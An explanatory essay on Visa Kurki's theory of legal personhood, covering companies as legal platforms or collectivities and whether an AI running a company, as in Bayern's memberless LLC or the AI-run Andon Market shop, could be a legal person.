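# Visa Kurki on companies as legal persons and what they show about legal personhood for AI

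## What counts as a legal person on Kurki's theory

A legal person is, roughly, someone or something with its own standing in law, such as the owner of a house, a party to a contract or the plaintiff in a lawsuit. Western legal systems mostly agree on who the legal persons are. They include born human beings, called natural persons, and companies, universities and states, called artificial persons. Animals and machines are not legal persons. There have been efforts to extend this list. Activists have asked courts to recognize chimpanzees as legal persons, and New Zealand's parliament has declared a river one. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would make them responsible for making good any damage they cause.

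Visa Kurki is a Finnish legal philosopher at the University of Helsinki. He took his doctorate at Cambridge in 2017 and has written two books, *A Theory of Legal Personhood* (2019) and *Legal Personhood* (2023). The earlier book's chapter on AI, *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, offers a framework for the debate and takes no side on whether any AI should be a legal person. Kurki came to the topic through a master's thesis on animal rights. In an interview on the University of Cambridge's page *Dr Visa AJ Kurki*, he recalls finding almost everywhere the premise that animals have no legal rights because they are not legal persons, which made less sense to him the more he thought about it.

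### The Orthodox View and its trouble with animals

Until recently nearly every lawyer who defined a legal person did so by way of rights and duties. Kurki calls this the Orthodox View. It comes in several versions:

- On the Rights-or-Duties version, anything that holds a legal right or bears a legal duty is a legal person.
- On the Rights-and-Duties version, it must have both. A New York court reasoned this way in 2014 when it refused to recognise a chimpanzee as a person. Newborns bear no duties either, so on this version they are not persons, which hardly anyone would accept.
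- On the Capacity-for-Rights version, a legal person is whatever the law has made eligible to hold rights. This is the standard definition in continental Europe.
- For the legal theorist Hans Kelsen, the person is not the flesh-and-blood human being at all. The person simply is the set of rights and duties that the law ascribes to that human being.

Whether any of these works depends on what a right is. The most important kind here is the claim-right, which corresponds to a duty someone else owes the holder. If Maria owes Ali money, Ali has a claim-right against her. Jane's freedom to look into her neighbour's garden is weaker, since the neighbour may put up a fence. On the will theory, Ali holds the right because he controls Maria's duty and can demand the money or let her off, while on the interest theory he holds it because payment typically serves his interests. Kurki prefers the interest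 theory and adds that the holder of a claim-right must normally have ultimate value, which means mattering for its own sake. A law against demolishing a historic house creates no duty owed to the house, but protects it for the benefit of the people who care about it.

Animal cruelty laws give people duties that serve animals' interests, so on the interest theory animals already hold some legal rights. Slaves in the American South before the Civil War also held some. They could, for instance, appeal against criminal convictions, which counts as a right even on the will theory. Yet lawyers class both animals and those slaves as nonpersons. So the Orthodox View, the modern theories of rights and the ordinary beliefs about who is a person cannot all be correct.

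Switching to the will theory removes animals' rights, but it also removes babies' rights, since a baby cannot demand or waive anything. Kurki described this dilemma in an earlier chapter, *Why Things Can Hold Rights*, using foetuses as the example for the interest theory. On that theory, foetuses hold rights against certain forms of abortion, so if holding rights makes something a legal person, foetuses are already legal persons.

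A defender of the Capacity-for-Rights version might answer that animals lack the general eligibility to hold rights, even if the law protects them. Kurki thinks this eligibility makes sense in private law, where people acquire rights by buying, lending and suing, but not much sense elsewhere. A legislature that makes it a crime to torture a dog has already given the dog a right, and declaring that dogs "can hold rights" under criminal law would add nothing. He also imagines a woman who can sign contracts and own property but whom anyone may hit or kill without consequences. She has the capacity for rights, but it would be odd to call her a legal person.

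The strength of the objection depends on the beliefs it starts from. *Animals, slaves, and beyond* (Aalto-Heinilä and Karhu, 2021) examines the role that values play in those beliefs. Someone could keep the Orthodox View by accepting that every animal protected by a cruelty law is a legal person. But then the term would cover a dog that its owner is free to sell, and it would no longer be clear what campaigners for animal personhood are asking for.

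### Personhood as a bundle

Kurki's alternative, the Bundle Theory, models legal personhood on ownership. Many legal theorists analyse ownership as a bundle of separable rights and duties. An owner can lack one of them and still own the thing, as a landlord does who may not enter unannounced. Kurki similarly treats personhood as a bundle of what he calls incidents, and a legal person holds a large number of them.

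| Group | Incident | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Passive: substantive | Fundamental protections | The law protects the holder's life, liberty and bodily integrity |
| Passive: substantive | Capacity to benefit from special rights | A representative can make contracts in the holder's name |
| Passive: substantive | Capacity to own property | Land, money and goods can belong to the holder |
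| Passive: substantive | Insusceptibility to being owned | Nobody can own the holder |
| Passive: remedies | Standing | The holder, or a representative, can go to court |
| Passive: remedies | Victim status | The holder can count as the victim of a crime |
| Passive: remedies | Capacity to undergo legal harm | A wrongdoer can owe the holder compensation |
| Active | Legal competences | The holder can exercise the other incidents without a representative, for example by signing a contract |
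| Active | Onerous legal personhood | Courts can hold the holder responsible under criminal law, tort law (which deals with compensation for wrongs) and so on |

The passive incidents require no ability to act, and an infant has all of them. Kurki's example is a baby, Mari. If someone injures her, a representative can sue in her name, the compensation belongs to her, and in a serious case she counts as the victim of a crime. She can own a house but cannot sell it, and no court will punish her. Solveig, an adult of sound mind, has the active incidents as well, so she can sign her own contracts and is legally responsible for her own wrongs. A dog has almost none of the incidents in the table, despite animal cruelty laws.

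Children acquire active personhood gradually. Under Finnish law, custodians decide a child's religious affiliation, but from the age of twelve the child can block a change. From fifteen, a child can join or leave a religious community with the custodians' written consent, and an adult can do so without anyone's consent.

An entity can have some incidents of legal personhood without the others, so it can be a legal person in some respects and not in others. Slaves in the American South were nonpersons for most purposes but could be prosecuted as persons. Medieval outlaws lost their rights, yet nobody could own them, so they were neither persons nor things. As Folková (2024) points out in *Beyond Dualism(s)*, Kurki sets no minimum number of incidents. He relies instead on how the incidents work together in society.

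In Kurki's example, people come to believe that humanoid household robots feel pain, and the legislature passes a Robot Welfare Act against gratuitous cruelty. If the robots have ultimate value, the Act gives them rights. But they would still be property, like animals under cruelty laws, and Kurki doubts that they would be legal persons. They probably would be if nobody could own them and the law treated an attempt to shut one down as attempted homicide.

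Ultimate value matters most for a being like Mari, who only receives protection. Others must be able to owe duties to a purely passive legal person, so such a person has to matter for its own sake. An AI without ultimate value could be a legal person only in the active sense, by bearing duties or exercising competences.

### Virginia's delivery robots

A law that Virginia passed in 2017 on delivery robots, the small wheeled machines that bring goods from shops to people's doors, can be used to test the theories. It was the first such law in the United States, according to FindLaw's *Should Sidewalk Robots Have Legal Rights as Pedestrians?* Under the Code of Virginia's section *Personal delivery devices*, a robot travelling along a sidewalk or crossing the street at a crosswalk has "all the rights and responsibilities" of a pedestrian in the same situation. The philosopher David Gunkel reads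 this literally, as giving the robots rights and responsibilities. If he is right, the robots are legal persons on the Orthodox View, even on the stricter version that requires both rights and duties.

Kurki doubts that Virginia's sentence should be read literally. He calls the habit of taking every legislative mention of rights literally Rights Deference, and he counters it with an example from Kelsen. A statute may provide that when a buyer fails to return goods in time, courts must treat the goods as if the buyer had approved them. This doesn't mean that the buyer really approved. The wording saves the legislature from repeating rules it has already written. Virginia's sentence may likewise be shorthand for applying the pedestrian rules to robots. The same Code of Virginia, in its article *Bicycles*, gives electric bicycles "all the rights and privileges" of a bicycle, along with its duties.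 Read literally, that would mean bicycles and electric bicycles have rights and duties too.

The surrounding provisions favour Kurki here. A robot "shall" carry an identifying number and a braking system, and only a manufacturer or operator can ensure this. The operator must keep at least $100,000 of liability insurance, and anyone who uses a robot to commit a crime is criminally liable for it. Humans monitor the robots remotely, according to Arlington County's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDDs) in Arlington*. The robots must also give way to pedestrians, which would be odd if they had all of a pedestrian's rights.

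Kurki does not claim to settle whether the robots hold rights, which would take a long discussion of theories of rights. The Bundle Theory's answer about personhood doesn't depend on whether they do. Even if Gunkel is right about the wording, the robots lack nearly everything in the table. They have owners, and a driver who crushed a robot would presumably compensate its owner, not the robot.

### Can a legislature make anything a person?

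Kurki thinks that legal personhood is open mainly to sentient beings and to group agents (organised groups that act as one, which is how he understands many companies), with AI systems as a possible third case. Gunkel and Jordan Wales, in a 2021 paper, hold instead that an AI is a legal person once a head of state, a legislature or a court decides that it is, whatever the AI is like. Kurki calls this the Anything-Goes View. On that view, Virginia's legislature could have made an AI a legal person by calling it a "person", though it never used the word.

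Kurki asks whether parliament could make a legal person of a sip of coffee he took at 5.35pm on 26 June 2022. It is hard to say what such a law would even mean, so there is some limit on what can be a legal person, and the argument is about where it lies. For Kurki, an entity can be a legal person only if things can go well or badly for it, and active personhood also requires a capacity for rational action.

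Kurki also answers the objection that law is whatever the lawmaker enacts. Kurki agrees that a legislature can enact what it likes within constitutional limits, but scholars still have to explain what the enactment does. A law that declares a river a person may be valid even if the best account of it is that someone other than the river now holds certain rights. This reply is sound as far as it goes, since scholars have argued for more than a century about whether companies exist over and above their members, and no statute on companies has settled the question.

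This shows only that calling the river a legal person does not settle whether it is one. To settle that, Kurki needs his test of interests and ultimate value, which an opponent can reject. New Zealand's 2017 act describes the Whanganui River as an "indivisible and living whole" with metaphysical as well as physical elements, and people who share that outlook can easily ascribe interests to the river. Kurki does not share it, and he attaches the river's rights and duties to the sentient beings who depend on the river. Folková observes that his otherwise analytical theory rests here on a moral judgment about what has value.

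Kurki admits that the criteria are partly ethical. He also distinguishes the lawyer working inside a legal system, who may have to speak as if a sacred rock had a will, from the outside analyst, who does not. This makes his position easier to accept, but it also means that less depends on whether he is right, since a New Zealand judge will presumably treat the river as a party either way. His analysis can still change our view of whose interests the arrangement serves, and that is worth knowing when someone proposes to make a machine a legal person.

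### Is the bundle worth its complexity?

The most serious complaint against the Bundle Theory is that it is complicated and draws no sharp line between persons and nonpersons. Kurki concedes both points, and the Orthodox View does better on both. Raffael Fasel, in *Shaving Ockham* (2021), a review of the first book from the standpoint of animal rights law, argues that the complexity is unnecessary because a legal person can be defined simply as a holder of fundamental legal rights. By these he means protections of basic interests that other considerations cannot easily override and that the holder or a representative can enforce in court. Humans have such rights, while animals and foetuses in most places have only weaker ones, as slaves did. Companies, he says, have some fundamental rights in many jurisdictions, such as the right to property. Fasel adds that the leading American advocates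 of animal personhood, Steven Wise and Gary Francione, meant legal personhood in this sense, and that Kurki read them uncharitably.

This proposal is attractive for animals but looks weaker for companies. Kurki notes that business corporations in Europe are legal persons even though they typically do not hold human or constitutional rights. Fasel also leaves duties out of his discussion. That matters little for a chimpanzee, but more for companies and AI systems, where much of the argument is about who signs contracts and who pays.

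Kurki has since offered a partial compromise. He calls anything that holds a legal right or bears a legal duty a "legal subject", which the formal definitions describe adequately, and reserves "legal person" for holders of the larger bundle. Animals can then be subjects of animal welfare law without being legal persons, and a delivery robot is at most a subject of traffic law.

Fasel had already objected to the distinction as drawn in the 2019 book. Civil-law countries, which have codified law in the Roman tradition, largely use the two terms as synonyms. Courts also manage well with phrases like "person for the purposes of habeas corpus" (the procedure for challenging a detention). In 2020 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court found that the civil code's definition of a person does not govern every area of Swiss law. Fasel would rather speak of several legal personhoods that resemble one another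 but need not share a common core. He also asks what function is supposed to hold Kurki's single bundle together. Siltala (2021), in *Earth, Wind, and Fire, and other dilemmas*, likewise complains that the book never explains what we need the concept for.

Kurki keeps the incidents of legal personhood in one bundle because they depend on one another in practice. Fasel is right that this dependence has to be shown case by case, and it may not hold for some kinds of personhood. It holds quite well where money is involved, because a court that orders an AI to pay damages achieves nothing unless the AI can own something to pay them with.

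## How to tell what kind of thing a company is

Companies are the usual evidence for the Anything-Goes View. Western legal systems treat companies as persons even though nobody can see or touch them, which may suggest that a legislature could do the same for a river or a machine. Kurki (2022), in *Can Nature Hold Rights?*, replies that this argument confuses two meanings of "corporation". "Apple Inc." can mean a purely legal creation, which came into being when someone filed the articles of incorporation. Kurki calls this a legal platform, a named bundle of rights and duties through which someone acts in law. "Apple Inc." can also mean an organisation of people with a hierarchy and a company culture. Kurki calls this an incorporated collectivity, a group to which the law has given the status of a corporation.

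Companies do not show that just anything can be a legal person, on either meaning of the term. If a legal person is a platform, then only bundles of rights and duties can be legal persons, and a river could no more be one than it could be a debt. Kurki points out that human beings could not be legal persons in this sense either. If a legal person is instead whoever holds the bundle, companies show that groups of people can be legal persons as well as individuals. That is a much weaker claim than that anything can be one, since an organised group can pursue aims and act on them, which a river cannot.

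Anyone assessing a claim about a company therefore first has to work out whether it is about the platform or about people and how they work together. "Apple Inc. owes a supplier money" is about the platform, while "Apple decided to drop a product" is about the people and their work together.

"Corporation" is a wider term than "company". It also covers universities and nonprofits, and Roman cities could already own property and make contracts in their own name. In a published review of the essay *Not Quite Like Us?*, Kurki objects to its description of corporations as mere legal constructs that serve essentially to shield shareholders. He says corporations are constructs only in the broad sense that the legal personhood of human beings is also a construct.

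### Mary and Mary Inc.

Kurki explains platforms with the example of Mary, who starts a veterinary practice and wants to keep its money and debts separate from her own. She sets up a company, Mary Inc., that she alone owns. She can now sign contracts and own things under two "legal masks". Every platform has the first three features below, and a company's platform typically also has the fourth.

- It has a name, such as "Mary" or "Mary Inc."
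- It is integrated, which means that the rights and duties inside it affect one another. Mary can lose her house because of a contract she signed. If one bad loan bankrupts Mary Inc., all its other creditors will feel it.
- It is separate, at least partly, from other platforms.
- It is transferable. Mary can sell Mary Inc. whenever she likes, while the platform "Mary" stays with her for life.

The separation between Mary's two platforms works in only one direction. Suppose Mary Inc. owes $80,000 for an X-ray machine and has only $30,000 left. The seller can take the $30,000 but not Mary's house or savings. Now suppose the practice is doing well, but Mary has failed to repay a personal loan. Her lender can get at the wealth in Mary Inc. because she owns the company, though in practice the lender will probably have to go through her shares, and the company's own creditors come first.

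A company can be more or less separate from its owners, and it is usually more separate when it has many of them. A lender to one of a thousand shareholders may end up with her shares but cannot seize the company's buildings. Lawyers call this entity shielding. In *Reining in Big Tech Corporations*, Watson (2026) lists it among the attributes that corporations receive from the state, along with perpetual existence and capital lock-in, which keeps shareholders from withdrawing their money at will.

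Kurki holds that a platform is only the rights and duties in it. When a business sets up dozens of subsidiaries for tax purposes and moves assets and debts between them, it can seem that nothing "becomes" a legal person. Kelsen's definition of a person as a set of rights and duties fits such subsidiaries well, but it is less convincing for a company with a large staff and its own way of making decisions.

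### The traditional theories

The long dispute over what companies are has mostly been among three theories. According to the association theory, a company is a number of individuals who have come together, and its interests are really theirs. Kurki thinks the American politician Mitt Romney meant this when he said "Corporations are people, my friend".

On the grant theory, a company is a creation of the law. Pope Innocent IV took an early step in this direction when he declared monasteries fictional persons that could own assets but could not be excommunicated. Watson defends a current version, arguing that modern corporations, particularly the big technology platforms, are artificial entities that states create and empower rather than private contracts.

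The German jurist Otto von Gierke, who held the real-entity theory, thought that a corporation is a group with a life and will of its own, and that incorporation only recognises what already exists. Banaś (2025), in *Ontology of Legal Personhood*, writes that realists of this kind expect a group to have certain properties before it can bear rights and duties.

The choice of theory can affect what a company may do. People who hold the grant theory tend to say that companies have only the rights the law has explicitly given them, and may add that limited liability is a privilege that justifies extra duties. The association theory supports more rights for companies, because on this view a company's rights are an extension of its members' rights.

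These theories are less opposed than they are usually presented as being. An association theorist and a real-entity theorist disagree about whether the company exists apart from its members, but both can agree that it grew out of private enterprise. The theories also answer different questions. Kurki notes that one could believe companies really exist as groups and still deny that this gives them constitutional rights. Any such rights would then have to come from the shareholders' rights, as the association theory holds. Kurki's own view of what companies are is closest to the real-entity theory, but his notion of a platform is compatible with much of what grant theorists say.

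### Searle and Hindriks

The philosophers John Searle and Frank Hindriks disagree about what happens when people form a company. A banknote is a piece of printed material that counts as money because people treat it as money. Searle argues that companies are different because founders create them "out of thin air", with no earlier object that now counts as the company. Hindriks thinks that a company's members count as the company. They make up the organisation, and the law gives them, as an organisation, a particular status.

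Kurki thinks Searle and Hindriks can both be right because they are describing different things. Searle writes that a company consists of power relationships between actual people, which suggests he has the platform in mind. Hindriks is describing the incorporated collectivity. When ten vets who have shared a practice for years incorporate it, they create a bundle of rights and duties that did not exist before, as Searle says. The vets were already there, and as a group they gain a new legal status, as Hindriks says.

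This works well for the ten vets but less well for Mary. Hindriks says that "one or more persons" constitute an organisation, so Mary alone could count as Mary Inc. An incorporated collectivity in Kurki's sense needs a group. The two philosophers may therefore still disagree about one-person companies, even after Kurki has separated the two meanings.

Banaś accepts that "legal person" is ambiguous in the way Kurki describes, but he gives less weight to what kind of thing holds the rights and duties. In his view, a legal person's rights, duties and powers need not differ depending on whether it is an aggregate, a physical entity or something imaginary. He seems to be right for most everyday purposes. The seller of the X-ray machine has the same claim for $80,000 whichever theory of companies is true. The kind of thing a company is starts to matter when someone asks whether it is a person in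 addition to its owner or only another name under which the owner acts.

### Companies with many members

Kurki argues that an ordinary company with several members is a person distinct from them. In *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* he bases this mainly on collective intentionality, the capacity of people to intend and do things together. The members of a company can settle on a plan that none of them would have chosen alone, and then carry it out. Kurki compares incorporation to a cloak that makes such a group visible to the law, so that it can make enforceable deals. The group needs no mind of its own for this. *Responsibility of Groups*, which draws on the work of the philosopher Raimo Tuomela, treats a business company as a group agent whose goals and beliefs are "extrinsic", meaning that people, primarily the group's members, attribute them to it.

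Second, one member of a shared company normally cannot close it alone. Mary can close Mary Inc. whenever she likes, but one of the ten vets cannot close the shared practice if the others want to keep it open.

Kurki also needs to explain how a group can hold a claim-right, since he normally reserves claim-rights for beings with ultimate value and a company is not sentient. He borrows an idea from Tuomela about what people owe to groups. If Mary buys a service from a group of friends, she owes the price to the group rather than to any one of them. The friends may not yet have decided whether to put the money back into their project, divide it among themselves or give it to charity. Kurki concludes that the group has interests that we can explain by reference to its members but cannot reduce to their individual interests. The members still matter, because they have committed themselves to the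 project and probably have a say in what happens to the money.

The example shows that no individual friend holds the right, but not that the group holds it as an entity distinct from its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* explains that some defenders of group rights treat the group itself as the right-holder, while others think the members hold the right jointly. Joint holding would explain Mary's debt equally well. Kurki could probably accept this, since he already says that a group's capacity to hold rights depends on its consisting of sentient beings.

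Lovett and Riedener (2021) defend a similar middle position in moral philosophy. We can owe it to an organisation to keep a promise or show gratitude, but organisations have no right to life or to vote. They explain this pattern by individuals' interest in taking part in successful collective action. In their view, neither the individual members alone nor the organisation alone can explain it.

All this fits a group of friends better than a large listed company. Many of the company's shareholders own their shares through a pension fund and could not name its products, so they have hardly committed themselves to its project. The people who plan and act together are mostly managers and employees. Kurki seems to be thinking of them when he describes Apple as a collectivity with a hierarchy and a culture, but of the owners when he says that no single member can revoke the arrangement. In a small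 partnership these are the same people, but in a listed company they mostly aren't, so it is less clear whose shared intentions make the company a person.

### One-person companies

A one-person company has no group behind it. In his 2019 book, Kurki says that such companies are not legal persons but give their owners a new legal platform. He repeats the point in 2022 using the example of Matti, who starts a one-person company and gets a second platform that he can sell. If Mary, the sole owner of Mary Inc., rents her garage to the company, a court will treat this as a lease between two parties. On Kurki's account, Mary is on both sides of the lease.

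This departs from how lawyers ordinarily talk, and Kurki does not always hold to it. A note in his 2023 book lists single-person corporations among artificial persons, though as ones that attach to a human individual rather than a group. The two books are probably compatible, because Kurki explains in the 2023 book that people also use "legal person" for the bundle itself, and in that sense Mary Inc. is a new legal person. He still describes it there as one of Mary's two masks, so a reader who takes only the classification from that book will misunderstand his theory.

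A more serious difficulty is that Mary Inc. can own property, make contracts and go to court, just as the ten vets' company can, so counting incidents will not tell the two apart. Kurki separates them by asking who holds the bundle and whether that holder is distinct from the owner. This is a reasonable question, but it adds to the Bundle Theory as he usually summarises it.

It can be hard to tell what kind of thing a company is. In *Salomon v Salomon*, an 1897 English case that lawyers often cite for the separate personality of companies, Aron Salomon held nearly all the shares in his boot-making company, and his wife and five of his children held one each. With seven members, the company looks like a collectivity, but in practice Salomon ran the business as his own, which makes it look like Mary Inc. The House of Lords decided that he did not have to pay the company's debts. Kurki reads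 the case as mainly about limited liability. On that reading, the court only had to decide how separate Salomon's legal platform was from the company's. It did not have to decide whether there was a second person besides Salomon, and Kurki's criteria don't settle that question.

### A foundation whose managers do not care

Some corporations have no members. Kurki imagines a foundation whose purpose is to preserve an old manuscript, and whose board members have no personal interest in whether the manuscript survives. He maintains that the foundation can still hold claim-rights. As an administrator, each board member has an interest in carrying out her tasks without interference. If she resigns, this interest passes to her successor along with her duties and powers.

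The interest also needs a source. Kurki says it comes from the founders, who considered the manuscript important enough to set up a foundation for it. If a firm takes the foundation's money for a fireproof cabinet and never delivers the cabinet, the firm has failed in a duty to the foundation, even if no one on the board cares.

On this account, it is hard to say who has been wronged. The ten vets have a stake in their practice, which is why Kurki can trace the group's rights back to them. The foundation's board members have no such stake, and its founders may be long dead. In the 2022 article, Kurki describes a foundation or trust as possibly "not really representing anyone at all". He could answer that someone must hold the right to the cabinet, since the firm plainly owes it, and that the foundation is the only candidate. That is a good reason for a court to let the foundation sue, but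 it is a weaker explanation of the right than the one he gives for groups, because it leaves only a purpose that somebody once chose and an administrator carrying it out.

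## How to test whether an AI running a company is a legal person

Mary signs contracts for Mary Inc., and a foundation's board signs them for the foundation. When an AI signs instead, we have to ask whether it can make a contract and, if so, whose contract it is.

### Whether an AI can make a contract

Suppose an AI agrees to buy candles from a supplier every month for a year. According to *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, this makes sense as a contract if the supplier can rely on the AI to adjust its later conduct to the agreement, for instance by keeping enough money to pay. The AI doesn't need to experience anything when it signs. The supplier can take the intentional stance, which means predicting the AI's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. Kurki allows that a moral contract might require real mental states, but he is certain that a legal one does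 not.

An AI can pass this test without keeping every contract. Kurki imagines a small hotel that has promised one of its three suites to a family of four. A family of twelve then asks for the whole hotel. The owner moves the first family to a place across the road at a 30 per cent discount, which breaks the contract but leaves everyone better off. Kurki thinks the maker of a commercial AI might well want it to behave like this owner.

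Kurki wrote with "strong AI" in mind, meaning an AI that can act like a human being in the relevant respects. AI agents now run small businesses, so we can try the test on a real one. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* describes Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. The startup Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and handed the space to an AI agent named Luna, with instructions to turn a profit. Luna chose the concept, set the prices, found the stock and hired the staff. A post in Luna's voice on the shop's website, Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, describes Luna making dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, and asking "the Board" when it gets stuck.

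Luna's reliability has been mixed. It failed to schedule anyone for opening day, according to SFist (2026), but got one of its new employees to come in at the last minute. In August it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had to be reminded of the policy it had written.

A supplier would worry about an AI that forgets a staff policy, because the supplier needs it to act in October on what it signed in April. Forgetting the policy is not a breach of contract, though, and human managers forget things too. A file of signed contracts might be enough to fix the problem. We can't learn from the shop whether anyone would trust Luna on its own credit, because Andon Labs backs it. The startup formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay, as Fortune (2026) reports, and the landlord has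 the startup's signature.

Passing the test would also not be enough to make Luna a party to contracts. It would only mean that such an arrangement makes sense, and the law would still have to give Luna the competence to enter into contracts. For example, a twelve-year-old may be very good at keeping promises but still lack the legal competence to sign a lease.

### Separateness and independency

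Writers on AI and contracts usually treat the AI as a tool, a representative or a legal person. If the AI is a tool, like a word processor, its owner is bound by what it produces. When a programming error makes it leave out an important clause, the contract is most likely valid, and the owner can at best sue the programmer. If the AI is a representative, the contract may be invalid when the AI has exceeded its authority. If the AI is a legal person, the AI itself is the party to the contract.

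Kurki objects that these options conflate two things that can vary separately. Separateness is how far the assets and debts the AI controls are distinct from its owner's. Independency is how far the AI's legal acts count as its own and are valid without anyone else's approval. For example, if a teenager has money in her own name, her father's creditors cannot claim it, so her legal platform is separate from his. But she is not independent, because as her guardian he has some say in how she spends it.

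| Level | Separateness | Independency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unity: everything the AI handles belongs to the owner's platform | Assimilation: the law treats the AI's acts as the owner's |
| 2 | Partial separation: the AI controls a platform that is partly separate, and the owner can revoke the arrangement | Dependency: someone can, for example, cancel the AI's contracts afterwards |
| 3 | Total separation: the AI controls a completely separate platform, and the arrangement is irrevocable | Independency: the AI needs nobody's approval |

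In his 2023 book, Kurki adds a third scale, responsibility, which measures whether the law attributes harm to the AI or to someone else.

Kurki applies the two original scales to a bank whose trading software buys and sells faster than a human could, mostly without human intervention. But the software trades in the bank's name and with the bank's money, and the bank must honour every deal. The case therefore falls at the lowest level on both scales, unity and assimilation.

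The bank could instead treat the AI as its representative. The AI's deals would then not always bind the bank, so the arrangement would be one of dependency. How separate the AI is from the bank depends on what happens when the AI exceeds its authority. If the other party can claim damages from the AI, the AI must be able to own something to pay with, and the arrangement is one of partial separation. If the other party can't claim damages from the AI, the arrangement remains one of unity.

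The bank could also set up a subsidiary and let the AI run it. This is partial separation because, as with Mary and Mary Inc., the separation works in only one direction, and the bank can revoke it. The AI is dependent if a board can cancel its large trades afterwards, but independent if the bank stays out of individual trades, even though the bank can still close the subsidiary.

Luna is near the bottom of both scales, despite its freedom in running the shop. Andon Labs holds the lease, employs the staff and presumably holds the suppliers' contracts. According to Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, Luna recommended the dismissal, and humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. So even the dismissal was not Luna's own legal act. The scales measure how the law treats an AI's acts, so an AI can make nearly all the decisions in a business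 without moving up them.

Calling Luna an owner doesn't change its legal status either. The shop's home page calls Andon Market "AI-owned" and Luna its "Owner", but Andon Labs still holds the lease. Similarly, Kurki has seen no evidence that the robot Sophia's supposed Saudi citizenship had any legal effect, and he regards it as a marketing stunt.

### The subsidiary as a peculium

The AI in charge of the bank's subsidiary can decide whether to sue a debtor or let the debt go, and the subsidiary's debts are not the bank's. On the Orthodox View, this seems to be enough to make the AI a legal person. Kurki disagrees and compares the arrangement to the Roman *peculium*, property that a master let his slave manage. The slave could trade with it and make contracts. The master legally owned whatever the slave acquired and had to pay the slave's creditors, but only up to the value of the peculium.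 He could take the peculium back at any time.

The peculium extended the master's own legal personhood and did not make the slave a legal person. Kurki thinks the AI-run subsidiary likewise extends the bank's legal personhood. The most important incident of legal personhood here is that nobody can own a legal person.

This fits what he says about companies with many members. If a group of investors owned the subsidiary together, the company could be a person distinct from them, but the AI would only be something like a chief executive carrying out their shared plans. Children are in a different position, because a guardian supervises a child's dealings but cannot simply absorb the child's property into his own.

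The result changes if the owner cannot take the company back. Kurki says that a slave who gained complete and irrevocable control of a company would become a legal person, though a very special one. Her legal name would be something like "Mary Inc.", and she could not marry. An AI with the same control would also be a legal person.

### Bayern's company without members

The American law professor Shawn Bayern has proposed a way to give an AI this kind of control. It uses the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible American form of company whose owners, called members, can write most of the rules themselves in an operating agreement. Bayern starts from the idea that a contract can attach legal consequences to almost any process. Two people can agree that one will owe the other money if the temperature passes a certain point, and they can do the same with an algorithm's output. Bayern (2019),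 in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it acts as the AI determines.
3. The founder transfers the AI's hardware and any intellectual property in it to the LLC.
4. The founder leaves the LLC, which now has no members.

The dispute is mostly about the founder's departure. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute that several states have adapted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. The 90-day period allows for cases like the death of a sole owner. Bayern argues that this limit is only a default, because it is not on the act's list of dissolution rules that an operating agreement cannot change. The founder can therefore waive it in advance, and the company can continue indefinitely without members.

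Kurki takes no position on whether this is good law and treats it as a thought experiment. Matt Scherer, Bayern's main critic on the law, relies partly on statutory definitions, such as New York's description of an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons" (*Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, 2018). He also thinks courts would reject the outcome as absurd.

Bayern has a good answer to the point about definitions. New York's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and the same statute provides for LLCs that have temporarily lost their members. He also points to "shelf" companies, which lawyers register without members and keep until someone needs one. But a company waiting for its first member is not much like one whose last member has left for good, and Bayern admits that they differ. These examples show that an LLC can lack members for a while, but not that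 any legislature meant to allow this permanently.

On absurdity, Bayern asks how the matter would reach a court. An AI-run LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours learn that an AI runs the company and sue. It is not clear what legal wrong they have suffered, or who should get the house if the court dissolves the company. This is a reason to expect courts to be slow to intervene, though a court might be quicker to act if the AI had defrauded someone.

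Bayern also offers alternatives in case the four steps fail. A founder could create two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and then leave both. Or an LLC could have 1,000 scattered members and require 990 of them to agree to any change, with 20 paid in advance to vote no. In the longer study *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, Bayern, Burri and colleagues look for similar possibilities in German, Swiss and British law. The law professor Lynn LoPucki has written that "the survival of the human race may depend" on rejecting Bayern's premises.

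In Kurki's terms, the memberless LLC is at the top of both scales. The company with 1,000 members is harder to place because its members could in theory take back control but will never manage to, and Kurki doesn't say whether an arrangement has to be irrevocable in law or only in practice. No private owner can revoke the arrangement in the memberless LLC, but courts and state agencies can still dissolve the company, whatever its operating agreement says. They can also dissolve companies that people run, so this power hardly counts against calling the AI a legal person.

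### AI Inc.

A company must be able to collect what others owe it, so someone must hold claim-rights against its debtors. An AI without ultimate value normally cannot hold them. Kurki avoids this problem by appealing to the administrator's role, which he also uses to explain the manuscript foundation's rights. If a single AI did all the foundation's work, it would hold claim-rights in the same way as a board member who doesn't care about the manuscript, and it would lose them when the foundation replaced it with a newer model.

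Kurki extends this to business with the example of a real estate tycoon who owns land in the Blackacre District. He wants to invest in companies there to raise the value of his land, but he is so unpopular that nobody will deal with him. He therefore creates AI Inc., gives it a lot of money, and makes its purpose to promote economic activity in the district. He then uses Bayern's method to leave an AI in control of it. A woman named Elisabeth later signs a contract with AI Inc. and owes the company $5,000.

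Kurki argues that only AI Inc. can hold the right to the money Elisabeth owes. The tycoon benefits if the district does well, but so does everyone else who owns land there. If Elisabeth fails to pay, that immediately sets back AI Inc.'s goals, while any effect on the tycoon is indirect.

This explains well why the tycoon doesn't hold the right, but it is less clear whether AI Inc. or the AI does. Kurki writes that AI Inc. holds it, but also that AIs can hold claim-rights as administrators of legal platforms, and he concludes that the AI is the legal person. The difference matters when someone replaces the software, because if the AI is the person, AI Inc.'s contracts pass to a different person with every new model. If the company is the person, we don't need to call the AI one.

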